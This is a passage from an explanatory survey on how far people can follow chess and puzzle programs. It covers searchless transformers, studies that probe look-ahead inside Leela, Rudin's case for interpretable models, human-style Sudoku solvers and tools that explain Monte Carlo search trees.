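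Another early project used inductive logic programming, the method behind the rules for noughts and crosses. According to Ai and colleagues, it learned optimal endgame play only at depths 0 and 1, and it limited each definition to seven clauses, plus or minus two, based on an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. That limit now looks high, since Ai and colleagues estimated only two to four clauses.

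Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Ivan Bratko and a colleague worked on a harder ending, in which White must checkmate a lone king with a bishop and a knight. This can take 33 moves with perfect play, and even grandmasters have failed to do it in a game. The researchers combined the table with explanations from an expert, who commented on positions that the learned rules handled badly. They produced an ordered list of goals, such as driving the king towards a corner that the bishop can attack. A player following the list still has to look a few plies ahead to find a move that achieves the next goal.

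Instructions of this kind are a new program rather than a summary of the table. A player who follows them can win without making the same moves as the table, and players usually care more about winning than about winning as fast as possible. But someone who wants to know which move the table gives still has to look it up.

### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

A neural network also compresses search results, though nobody designs it to be readable. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to evaluate each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken about 24 years to compute on a single processor.

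The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates from a position and a move. The largest had 270 million parameters. It plays by scoring every legal move and picking the best. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Memory of particular positions cannot explain the results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions in the main test also appeared in the training data.

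Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines with and without search. These are the ratings, which apply only within that tournament:

| Engine | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Largest new transformer | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, the source of the estimates | – | 2,711 |

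Without search, AlphaZero and Leela played the move rated highest by their policy network, the part that proposes moves. With search, they ran 400 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, which added 693 and 566 Elo points respectively. The new transformer matched Leela's policy network but finished 412 points behind Stockfish, so it would be expected to score about 9 per cent against it.

The best-known result is the transformer's rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the same site was only 2,299. To explain the gap, the researchers suggested that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups of players rarely meet, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski prefer "master" to "grandmaster"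 because nobody has tested such networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments. *CHSM8* (2026) used games against Stockfish to rate the 270-million-parameter network at 2,505 and a smaller one from the same project at 2,584, although the larger network had done better in the original tournament.

The program still used search in some positions. In a completely won position, the network often gave several moves the same top score and switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network estimated a winning chance above 99 per cent for each of its five best moves, the researchers had Stockfish choose among them. A separate rule dealt with moves that would cause a draw by repetition. These fixes seldom matter for the quality of individual moves, but a person reproducing the program's play would sometimes have to reproduce Stockfish's search too.

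The network's skill depends on how closely positions resemble those in its training data. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. The rules for moving pieces are the same, so the two-ply piece counter would work as before.

### Later networks and the value of search

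Later work improved the networks but didn't make search redundant. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each board square as a separate item and adapts to the way pieces move. The transformer added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which used it with search and beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues took Leela's version of this network and trained it further to play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points. Solving more puzzles therefore doesn't imply playing better. This matters because most studies of what happens inside these networks use puzzles.

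The gain from search can still be large. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one engine's rating rose from 1,658 with its policy network alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 of those 1,593 points, so shortening the search would weaken this engine much less than removing it.

Removing search wouldn't make the engine easy to follow either. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues scores about 30 moves in a typical position, so its tree has about 30 leaves, compared with 1,225 for the two-ply piece counter. But the network is a transformer, which applies nearly all of its 270 million parameters to each of the 79 items in its input. Scoring one move takes about 21 billion multiplications (270 million × 79), and scoring 30 moves takes about 640 billion. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about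 200,000 years to work out the network's next move.

### Looking for look-ahead inside a network

A person can skip those multiplications if the network carries out a simpler procedure that people can describe. It might rely on many rules of thumb about the current position, or it might calculate future moves in its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for evidence that Leela's policy network calculates future moves when run without its usual search. This network has 15 layers and stores a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the activations for one square and see how the move probabilities change.

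They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They counted each player's move separately, so the rook move is the third. For each puzzle, they created a slightly different position that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original.

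In layer 10, replacing the activations at the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers expected large effects at the altered square and at the destination of the first move. In each puzzle, the remaining square with the largest effect lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

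A second experiment traced how this information reached the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passed it from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Zeroing the one number that controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect.

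Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the destination of the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent when they gave the network random weights. The classifier shows only that the activations contain information about the future move, while the interventions show that the network used it. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network solved, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also concerns a single line of play, whereas a search compares several.

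*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and found signs of look-ahead to both, though they were much fainter for the seventh. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares lines to some extent. But the effects varied with the pattern of squares and with whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not rule out that the network was matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning.

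### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

Even a good description of the look-ahead would not be enough to predict the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer directly to the output stage to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer.

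They collected 8,648 such positions and repeated the earlier tests. The look-ahead worked in much the same way as in solved puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the positions, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead of the correct one. The network's value head, which predicts the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent.

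Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the researchers don't know how the network implements it.

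These positions show why simulatability requires a person to follow every calculation that leads to the output. A person who understood only the look-ahead would identify the winning line but wrongly predict that the network would play it.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to describe much more of the calculation. They approximated the layers of a newer Leela network with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a chess meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". Three players scored how consistently the features matched something on the board. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons.

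In the position the researchers studied most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network assigned this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the researchers copied the feature for a defending rook onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. When they switched off the feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. Removing that pawn from the board had almost the same effect.

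This comes closer to decomposability than to simulatability. A researcher can use the features to identify which facts about the position affected the choice, and the interventions confirm those effects. But some features have no clear interpretation, and the explanation came from experiments on the network rather than from a calculation that a person could repeat for the next position. The two-ply piece counter would find the same checkmate every time, because its rules give checkmate the highest possible score.

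### A shallow search with a learned evaluation

A designer could also keep the search shallow enough for a person to read, and use a network only to score the leaves. *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (Maesumi, 2020) describes such an engine. Its alpha-beta search went five plies deep, and its network learned from 20 million positions that Stockfish had scored at depth 12. In 83 per cent of 500 test positions, the engine chose a move as strong as Stockfish's choice at depth 23.

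The result shows that a learned evaluation can make up for some of the missing search depth, but it doesn't establish how well the engine plays. If the same rate held throughout a game, the engine would make about seven weaker moves in 40. The paper doesn't report how much weaker such moves were, and one of them could be enough to lose a game.

The evaluation is also less accurate than the paper claims. The reported average error of 0.85 pawns comes from converting a mean squared error of 0.017 into pawns without taking the square root. On the network's scale, 1 stands for 50 pawns, so the root-mean-square error is √0.017 × 50, or about 6.5 pawns. Much of that error may come from positions that are already completely won or lost, where an error of several pawns seldom changes the best move.

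A person could draw parts of Maesumi's search tree and follow the minimax comparisons, but each score at a leaf takes about nine million multiplications. This table compares the programs, assuming 35 legal moves at every turn for the two searches and the best possible pruning for the five-ply one:

| Program | Positions or moves scored | Work for each | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ply piece counter | 1,225 | Counting the pieces | A few piece values |
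| Seven-piece endgame tables | About 20 | One lookup | 424 trillion entries |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | About 30 | 21 billion multiplications | 270 million parameters |
| Maesumi's five-ply engine | About 44,000 | 9 million multiplications | About 9 million parameters |

If a program has to search during the game, a person can follow it only if the tree is small or has a shortcut like the one through captures. A small tree is never enough by itself, because the table or the evaluation function can still be too hard to follow. The two-ply piece counter is simulatable because its tree is small and a person can remember its piece values and score any leaf in seconds.

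## Search programs designed to be followed

The two-ply piece counter plays poorly because it is so simple. Some researchers have sought a better tradeoff by making readability a requirement from the start. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this approach, though she was writing about courts and hospitals rather than games.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to keeping a black box and training a second, simpler model to explain it. An explanation that always matched the black box would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

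An explanation can agree closely with a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model works. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could match the predictions fairly well, but it would be a false account of how the first model works.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model. The shortcut through captures fits her argument exactly, because it always gives the same scores as the two-ply search and a programmer could use it instead. An explanation of a single decision can be complete and still much smaller than the program. In the small tree at the start, three leaves were enough to show why minimax prefers A to B. Nobody has found a shortcut like the one through captures for Stockfish, and a full proof of one of its choices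 can take trillions of lines.

Users may also fail to notice a bad explanation. In *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people to rate explanations of a search program's moves in a puzzle game. One type of explanation was a deliberate fake that supported the recommended move with reasons against it. It scored 3.45 out of 5 for usefulness, while the nine genuine types averaged about 3.25. The sample was small and most participants were new to the game, but the result suggests that favourable ratings are poor evidence of faithfulness.

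Rudin also argues that designers seldom have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data are structured and the features have a natural meaning. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest from more than 130 factors. She reports that three rules predict arrests as well as COMPAS does, by picking out men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Using fewer factors also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

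In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

### Testing the accuracy claim on chess

Chess seems to meet Rudin's conditions, because its data are structured and its features, such as "a white knight stands on d4", are meaningful. Yet simple chess programs lose badly to complex ones, and each extra ply of search reliably makes a program stronger.

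The difference probably lies in how much the input determines the answer. Whether someone will be arrested within two years depends on many things that no court record contains, so a simple model and a complex one can soon reach the same limit on accuracy. In chess, the position and the rules determine the result under perfect play, so a program that calculates further can keep finding things that a simpler one missed.

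Chess shows that Rudin's claim about accuracy doesn't automatically carry over from prediction to search, but it doesn't refute her. She denies only that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is inevitable, limits her recommendation mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and allows that some applications might need a black box, though she had not encountered one.

Her point about learning from a readable model applies better to chess. Anyone who works through the two-ply program can see that it ignores recaptures. Following captures until the position is quiet makes the program stronger, but it also makes the search longer and less regular. In New York the most accurate models were still sparse after all the corrections, whereas a chess program tends to become harder to follow with every repair.

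### When full strength is unnecessary

Many users don't need the best move. Baier and Kaisers mention chess teaching as a use for explainable search, and a teacher only has to play better than the pupil. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average rating on the chess site Lichess was 1,525 and that only a tenth of players were above 2,000. Ferreira estimated the rating of the engine Houdini at about 1,970 when it searched six plies. The two rating scales are not directly comparable, but a six-ply search would probably be enough to teach most of those players.

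Lowering the required strength makes the search smaller, but six plies is still too much for a pupil to work through by hand. With 35 moves in every position and perfect pruning, the search has 2 × 35³ − 1 = 85,749 leaves. At ten seconds each, evaluating them would take about ten days of nonstop work, and working out Houdini's evaluation function by hand would take much longer than ten seconds per position.

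In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that users often don't need interpretability itself. They want it as a means to something else, such as checking that a decision is justified or that a system doesn't discriminate, and there may be other ways to do that.

A tournament player who wants to know whether an opening move is sound can rely on Stockfish's record over a huge number of games without following any of its calculations. That record is less useful to a pupil, who will have to find the next move alone. It also doesn't help someone who suspects that the engine has made one of its rare mistakes, because a good record can't show whether a particular move is one of them.

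### A Sudoku solver that looks for easy steps

A designer can also let the program search without limit and restrict what it may present. Yngvi Björnsson, Sigurður Helgason and Aðalsteinn Pálsson did this for Sudoku in a 2021 paper. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) includes that paper in full. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each number from 1 to 9 once.

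Computers solve these puzzles easily by trying numbers and backing up when they reach a contradiction. People dislike working that way. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (2014) calls systematic search laborious and error-prone for them, and notes that they naturally reason from the constraints instead. Björnsson and his co-authors therefore allowed their solver to fill a cell only when one of four familiar strategies justified it:

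| Strategy | Why the number must go there | Base cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unique candidate, one dimension | No other cell in the group can take it, as a scan in one direction shows | 1 |
| Sole candidate | The cell's row, column and box rule out every other number | 3 |
| Unique candidate, two dimensions | No other cell in the group can take it, but a person has to scan in two directions | 5 |
| Naked double | Two cells in a group must share the same two numbers, which rules those numbers out elsewhere in the group | 10 |

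The solver looks for the sequence of steps with the lowest total cost, where

cost of a step = (2 − a/U)^δ × θⁿ × w + ξ × w

Here w is the base cost, U is the number of empty cells and a is the number of moves that the strategy currently offers. The cost of a step is higher when a is small, because a person has to search for a move, and δ controls how much this matters. The factor θⁿ lowers the cost of a strategy after n earlier uses. ξ is 10 the first time a strategy appears and 0 afterwards, so introducing a strategy adds ten times its base cost. This makes the solver less likely to introduce a difficult strategy for a single step.

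On a board with ten empty cells, the solution with the lowest total, 33 points, used the one-dimensional strategy ten times. The solution with the highest total, 342 points, filled in the same numbers but switched among all four strategies. Under the formula, first uses account for 10 points of the lower total and 190 of the higher one, so more than half of the gap comes from introducing three extra strategies.

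With this restriction, the solver fails on puzzles that require any other strategy. Björnsson and his co-authors accept this, because they would not count a solution by other means as explainable. To save time, the solver can also apply one strategy several times before considering another, but it may then miss the simplest solution.

In tests on 50 puzzles at each of three levels, the best solutions had an average cost of 411 points for simple puzzles, 501 for easy ones and 630 for intermediate ones. This increase is weaker evidence than it may seem that the formula measures how hard a solution is to understand, because the puzzle generator sets the levels by the sophistication of the strategies required, and the formula bases its costs on much the same thing. The researchers chose the base costs themselves and left asking players which solutions they understand to future work.

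A person can follow the solver's finished solution, in which every step has a reason they can check on the board. As with a short checkmate proof, they don't have to trust the program that found it. The solver itself is not simulatable. It compares many sequences, stores positions and abandons branches that require too much work, and a person sees none of this.

Most chess moves have no comparable solution. A Sudoku puzzle has no opponent, so one sequence of justified steps is enough, but justifying a chess move requires an answer to every reply. Björnsson and his co-authors point out that in chess an observer may need to know which unexpected reply refutes an attractive move. Their method also relies on the assumption that explaining each step separately explains the whole, which doesn't fit a quiet chess move that prepares a capture three plies later.

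### Solving without a fixed list of strategies

A solver with four named strategies works only on Sudoku. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (Espasa, Gent and colleagues, 2021) describes Demystify, a tool that handles a wide range of puzzles. A MUS, or minimal unsatisfiable subset, is a set of statements that contradict one another but would be consistent if any one were removed. To show that a cell must contain 9, the tool can assume that it doesn't and look for a small set of rules that makes this impossible. The smaller the set, the less a person has to keep in mind. The researchers compared the results with expert players' tutorials, which tests whether the steps resemble human reasoning but not whether a beginner can use them.

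*Minuet* (2018) comes closer to Lipton's definition, because it presents a complete Sudoku method for people to carry out themselves. The goal was for a person with pencil and paper to solve any single-solution puzzle in, say, under two hours. Designers rarely put a number on "reasonable time" like this. *Minuet* reports hundreds of very hard puzzles solved without a failure, but only conjectures that the method always works. As with Turing, the author tested their own procedure, so its success is weak evidence of how well other people would do. *Minuet* also notes that people sometimes finish sooner if they depart from the prescribed order, though they are then no longer simulating the method.

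### Chess tactics as readable rules

In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2022), Abhijeet Krishnan and Chris Martens tried to write down chess knowledge that a person could read and apply. They started from seven patterns that a 1992 program called PAL had learned by inductive logic programming. They turned each one into a rule that checks whether the pattern fits the position and, if so, suggests up to three moves. The rule for a fork, for example, looks for a move that attacks the king and another piece at once.

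The rules use only one ply of lookahead. They don't always determine a move, because in some positions no rule applies, and in others several do, with no obvious way to choose between them.

Krishnan and Martens measured coverage, the share of positions in which a rule applies, and divergence, which compares the suggested moves with an engine's favourite. For each position where the rule applies, they calculated

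error₁/log₂2 + error₂/log₂3 + error₃/log₂4

and took the average. An error is the difference between the engine's evaluation of its own best move and its evaluation of the suggested one. They used 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games and two engines, each limited to one ply: Stockfish 14 and Maia-1100, which imitates players near beginner level. Lower scores are better, but the two engines' scores are not comparable with each other.

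| Rule | Coverage | Divergence, Stockfish | Divergence, Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Every rule did worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluations, but five of the seven did better than random moves by Maia's. Krishnan and Martens concluded that the rules play like a beginner.

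The comparison with random moves may make the rules look worse than they are. The measure adds up errors, so a rule that suggests three moves accumulates more error than the random baseline, which appears from its description to suggest only one. Three random moves with the same average error would score 328 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or about 699, and only the skewer rule scores worse. The baseline also covers all positions, while each rule's score covers only those where it applies, and mistakes may be more serious in positions with checks and forks. A forced mate also counts as an arbitrarily large value, so a few missed mates could dominate an average.

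Even with a fairer baseline, the rules would have a weakness, because the definition of a fork doesn't require the forking piece to be safe from capture. A reader can see exactly why the rule suggests a move, and that the reason is not good enough. To fix the rule, a player would have to examine the opponent's replies, which is the search the rule was supposed to replace.

Krishnan and Martens proposed adding the rules to Maia, as a stand-in for a human player, and seeing whether it won more games. They didn't test the rules on people. The Maia test would show whether the rules suggest better moves than Maia's own, but not whether a person could remember them or recognise when they apply.

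### Agents that look one or two steps ahead

Outside board games, Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill built a simulated robot that scouts for a human teammate and looks only one step ahead. It weighs the possible results of its choices under uncertainty and uses sentence templates to explain parts of this reasoning. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), they tested the robot with people in an online simulation and reported that the explanations improved trust and team performance.

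A one-step search leaves out any benefit or danger that comes later, so it suits tasks in which each recommendation can be judged by its immediate results. In the experiment, participants decided whether to rely on the robot. They could do that well without being able to work out its next recommendation, so the experiment did not measure simulatability.

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Kin-Ho Lam and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent for a real-time strategy game. The agent searches a two-step tree and prunes it to a limited number of actions. Its states and actions make sense to a player, but learned models predict what will happen and how good the result is. A small group of AI experts and developers examined the tree through a special interface and found several significant flaws in the agent's reasoning.

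They could do this without recalculating anything. If the agent predicts that a weak force will defeat a strong one, a person who knows the game can object to that step, whatever produced it. The search is therefore decomposable even though it is not simulatable. However, pruning can remove a good action or a dangerous reply before anyone sees it. The people in the study were also experts, so it provides little evidence about ordinary players.

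### How far ahead people look

Evidence from unfamiliar games suggests that people naturally search far fewer than five or six plies ahead, which gives designers less reason to expect them to follow a program that searches that deeply. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 121 board games, almost all new to their participants. Most were variations on noughts and crosses, with different boards, rules for moving and conditions for winning. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, estimated how likely each game was to end in a win for the first player or a draw.

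The researchers compared these estimates with several computer models. Their own model looks one step ahead, scores each move by how much it advances the player's goal or blocks the opponent's, and chooses at random, favoring higher-scoring moves. It simulates about six games against itself and bases its estimate on the results.

| Model | Share of variation in people's estimates explained |
|---|---|
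| One step ahead, six imaginary games | 81% |
| Search about five steps deep, more sophisticated evaluation | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

Even a perfect model could explain only about 82 per cent of people's answers, because the answers weren't fully consistent, and the one-step model almost reached that limit. The deeper model also used a different evaluation, but changing the depth alone made the fit worse too. The five-step model needed roughly 500 times as many board evaluations as the one-step model.

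A person looking one step ahead may still picture a distant position, because each imagined game can run to its end, with every move along the way chosen with little thought. A handful of these long lines is much more like the random games that classic MCTS plays than like a full search tree.

The study describes beginners making quick judgments. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) that people search deeper as they gain experience with a four-in-a-row game. The five-step model of Collins and colleagues is a variant of the kind of model that fits these experienced players. Chess experts are also highly selective. De Groot's master looked at only 44 positions, while a full two-ply search has 1,225 leaves.

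These results suggest that a search designed for human readers should contain a few well-chosen lines rather than a complete two-ply tree, which is shallow enough but much wider than anything a person would examine voluntarily. None of the results establishes a limit on what people can follow with written rules and enough time.

### Programs that play like people

Making a search shallow doesn't make its moves more human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited fifteen versions of Stockfish to different depths and checked how often each chose the move that a human player had made. The stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level. The strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players, although it played far better than they did.

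A likely reason is that a shallow search makes different mistakes from a weak human player. The search covers everything up to a fixed depth and nothing beyond it, whereas a weak player can overlook a simple capture and yet, a move later, find a long sequence of checks.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a neural network, Maia, on human games. Maia uses no search and predicts the move a person would play, which may not be the best one. Its nine versions cover ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each is most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on. Maia matched human moves much more often than Stockfish or Leela did.

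*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presents Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters trained on 91 million online games. Allie uses the moves so far, the players' ratings and the time limit to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it and who will win. It has also learned when people resign.

Allie then adds Monte Carlo tree search. It runs an average of 50 rounds, in proportion to the predicted thinking time, so it searches more where it predicts a person would think longer. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points. A 49-point lead gives an expected score of about 57 per cent, close to an even match.

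People may find Allie easier to predict than Stockfish, since they can ask what a player of that level would do. But the published tests measure how well Allie predicts people, so they don't show whether this is true. A close match in strength doesn't show it either, because two players with the same rating can have very different styles. Without search, Allie picks each move at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, so even someone who knew those probabilities exactly would often guess wrong.

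Nobody could work out Allie's move by hand. If each of its 50 search rounds requires one new evaluation, and each parameter is used in one multiplication per evaluation, a single move takes about 18 billion multiplications, or about 5,600 years at ten seconds each. A beginner would probably enjoy playing Allie more than playing the piece counter, but the piece counter's next move can be worked out by hand.

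## Explaining the search tree of a full-strength program

Baier and Kaisers keep the original search at full strength and explain its individual decisions from outside the program, using its search tree. They mention the two-ply piece counter only as the kind of program they decided not to build.

### Why they start from the tree

One reason for this choice is that strong programs already exist, and Baier and Kaisers would like to turn them into chess teachers.

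A search tree also records which continuations the program compared, how often it tried each one and how they turned out. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers point out that an agent that has learned to act without searching can at most rank its options, because training leaves no record of why one ranks above another. An explanation can use the tree's records directly, so it doesn't need the kind of explanatory model Rudin objects to, a second model that imitates the program.

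They also think an explanation should cover a single decision and its possible consequences. A general account of how a program plays chess would be too abstract or too long to help a student with the next move. An account that leaves out future consequences would give too little information, as when a chess tutor says only that the upper left corner of the board mattered most.

Baier and Kaisers don't take the user through the search step by step, as a debugger would, so they give up simulatability from the start.

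*Explainable Search* sets out a research programme with six challenges. Explanations should be conversations, and information should flow in both directions, because a search usually has to stop before it has solved the position. A grandmaster may have good reasons to disagree with a program that a beginner should trust. Explanations should also adapt to a user over many sessions, cover options that the search ignored, and account for the neural networks that guide many searches. The last challenge is to let the need for explanation influence the search itself, so that an agent sometimes chooses behaviour that is easier for people to understand. That could reduce performance, so the programme as a whole is less committed to full strength than the tools the same researchers have built.

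### Choosing branches and summarising them

Baier and Kaisers built their tools for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). They reduce every explanation to two operations on a tree T = (N, E), where N is the set of positions and E is the set of moves.

Tree simplification picks small subsets of the tree's positions (N) and moves (E) to show the user. If the program chooses d3 and the user asks about b4, the smallest useful selection is the current position, the two moves and the two positions they lead to.

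Subtree summarisation describes everything below the selected positions. The designer first lists "scenarios", which are sets of positions that a user would recognise as good or bad, such as those in which a certain piece is safe. For each selected position, the tool then calculates

frequency of a scenario = simulations that reach it / all simulations through the position

These frequencies are more concrete than an expected score. The method computes them by counting simulations, so it doesn't carry over directly to Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search and runs no simulations.

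### Six commands

The tools work for Connect Four and for Breakthrough, a game in which both players try to get a piece to the far side of the board. The user can give six main commands:

| Command | What the user wants to know | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| explain decision | Why this move? | None |
| why not | Why not that move? | None |
| explore | What does the tree contain for a later position? | None |
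| think about | Would more search of one alternative change the choice? | Adds search below that move |
| expect response | Would the choice change if the opponent always answered a certain move in a certain way? | Repeats the search with that reply fixed |
| search together | Would the user's advice change the choice? | Repeats the search and pauses to ask for advice |

The answer to "explain decision" has three parts. The first part gives the principal variation and some alternatives to its moves, described in phrases such as "definitely worse" and "probably worse" that reflect confidence intervals. The second part describes the general situation. In Connect Four, this includes the lines of four each player is most likely to complete and a map of how strongly owning each square correlates with winning. In Breakthrough, it includes how strongly each piece's survival correlates with winning.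 The third part compares the recommended move with all the alternatives taken together.

The correlations may not be causal. A piece may survive more often in won games just because a quick win leaves the opponent no time to capture it, in which case protecting that piece would not help win the game.

With "search together", the program pauses when it reaches a position that seems important, for instance because many simulations have passed through it. The user can then suggest a move. In the current version, the search treats the suggestion as a fixed rule, so it can't reject the move later if it turns out to be wrong.

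### Following one "why not" question

Suppose a program playing Yellow in Connect Four has run 10,000 simulations and recommends column d. The user asks why it didn't choose column b. The tool finds both moves at the top of the tree and shows the most likely continuation after each, together with the alternatives that the search sampled most. It then compares the simulations below the two moves. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

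| | Column d | Column b |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 8,000 | 600 |
| Yellow wins | 4,960 (62%) | 270 (45%) |
| Red completes the line from c3 to f3 | 720 (9%) | 186 (31%) |

The user learns that column b wins less often and that one line for Red becomes much more dangerous. The answer is contrastive, so it can leave out the other five columns.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for Yellow's winning rate are about 61 to 63 per cent for column d and 41 to 49 per cent for column b. They don't overlap, so the tool could reasonably describe b as definitely worse. But the intervals account only for sampling error. The search may also have missed a strong reply to d, and more simulations of the same kind might miss it too.

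Baier and Kaisers report no user study. They leave it to future work to test whether the explanations help people play better, collaborate with a program or recognise its weaknesses.

### What users say about such explanations

Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, whose deliberately fake explanation scored so well, did ask users. They used SameGame, a one-player game on a 15 × 15 board filled with blocks in five colours. The player removes connected groups of the same colour, the blocks above fall, and a group of n blocks earns (n − 2)² points.

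Sironi and colleagues produced nine types of explanation by combining three kinds of information with three parts of the tree. The information came from search statistics, board features, or both. The parts of the tree were the position after the move, the alternatives to the move, and the expected sequence of moves.

In the example, the program recommends the move F11. The simplest statistical explanation is that F11 has the highest maximum score, 1,481 points, and that the program evaluated it 3,307,849 times. The sequence explanation based on board features is that F11 prepares the removal of a group of 40 blocks two moves later. Removing that group earns (40 − 2)² = 1,444 points, nearly all of the total.

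For each type, the 22 participants saw why the program recommended one move and why it didn't recommend another. They then rated the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5:

| Part of the tree | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the move | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Expected sequence | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Board features did better than statistics in every row. Understandability ratings differed less, from 3.27 to 4.23, so participants seem to have understood the statistics but not found them very useful. Eighteen of the 22 participants counted as experts in AI, so unfamiliarity with search was probably not the main problem.

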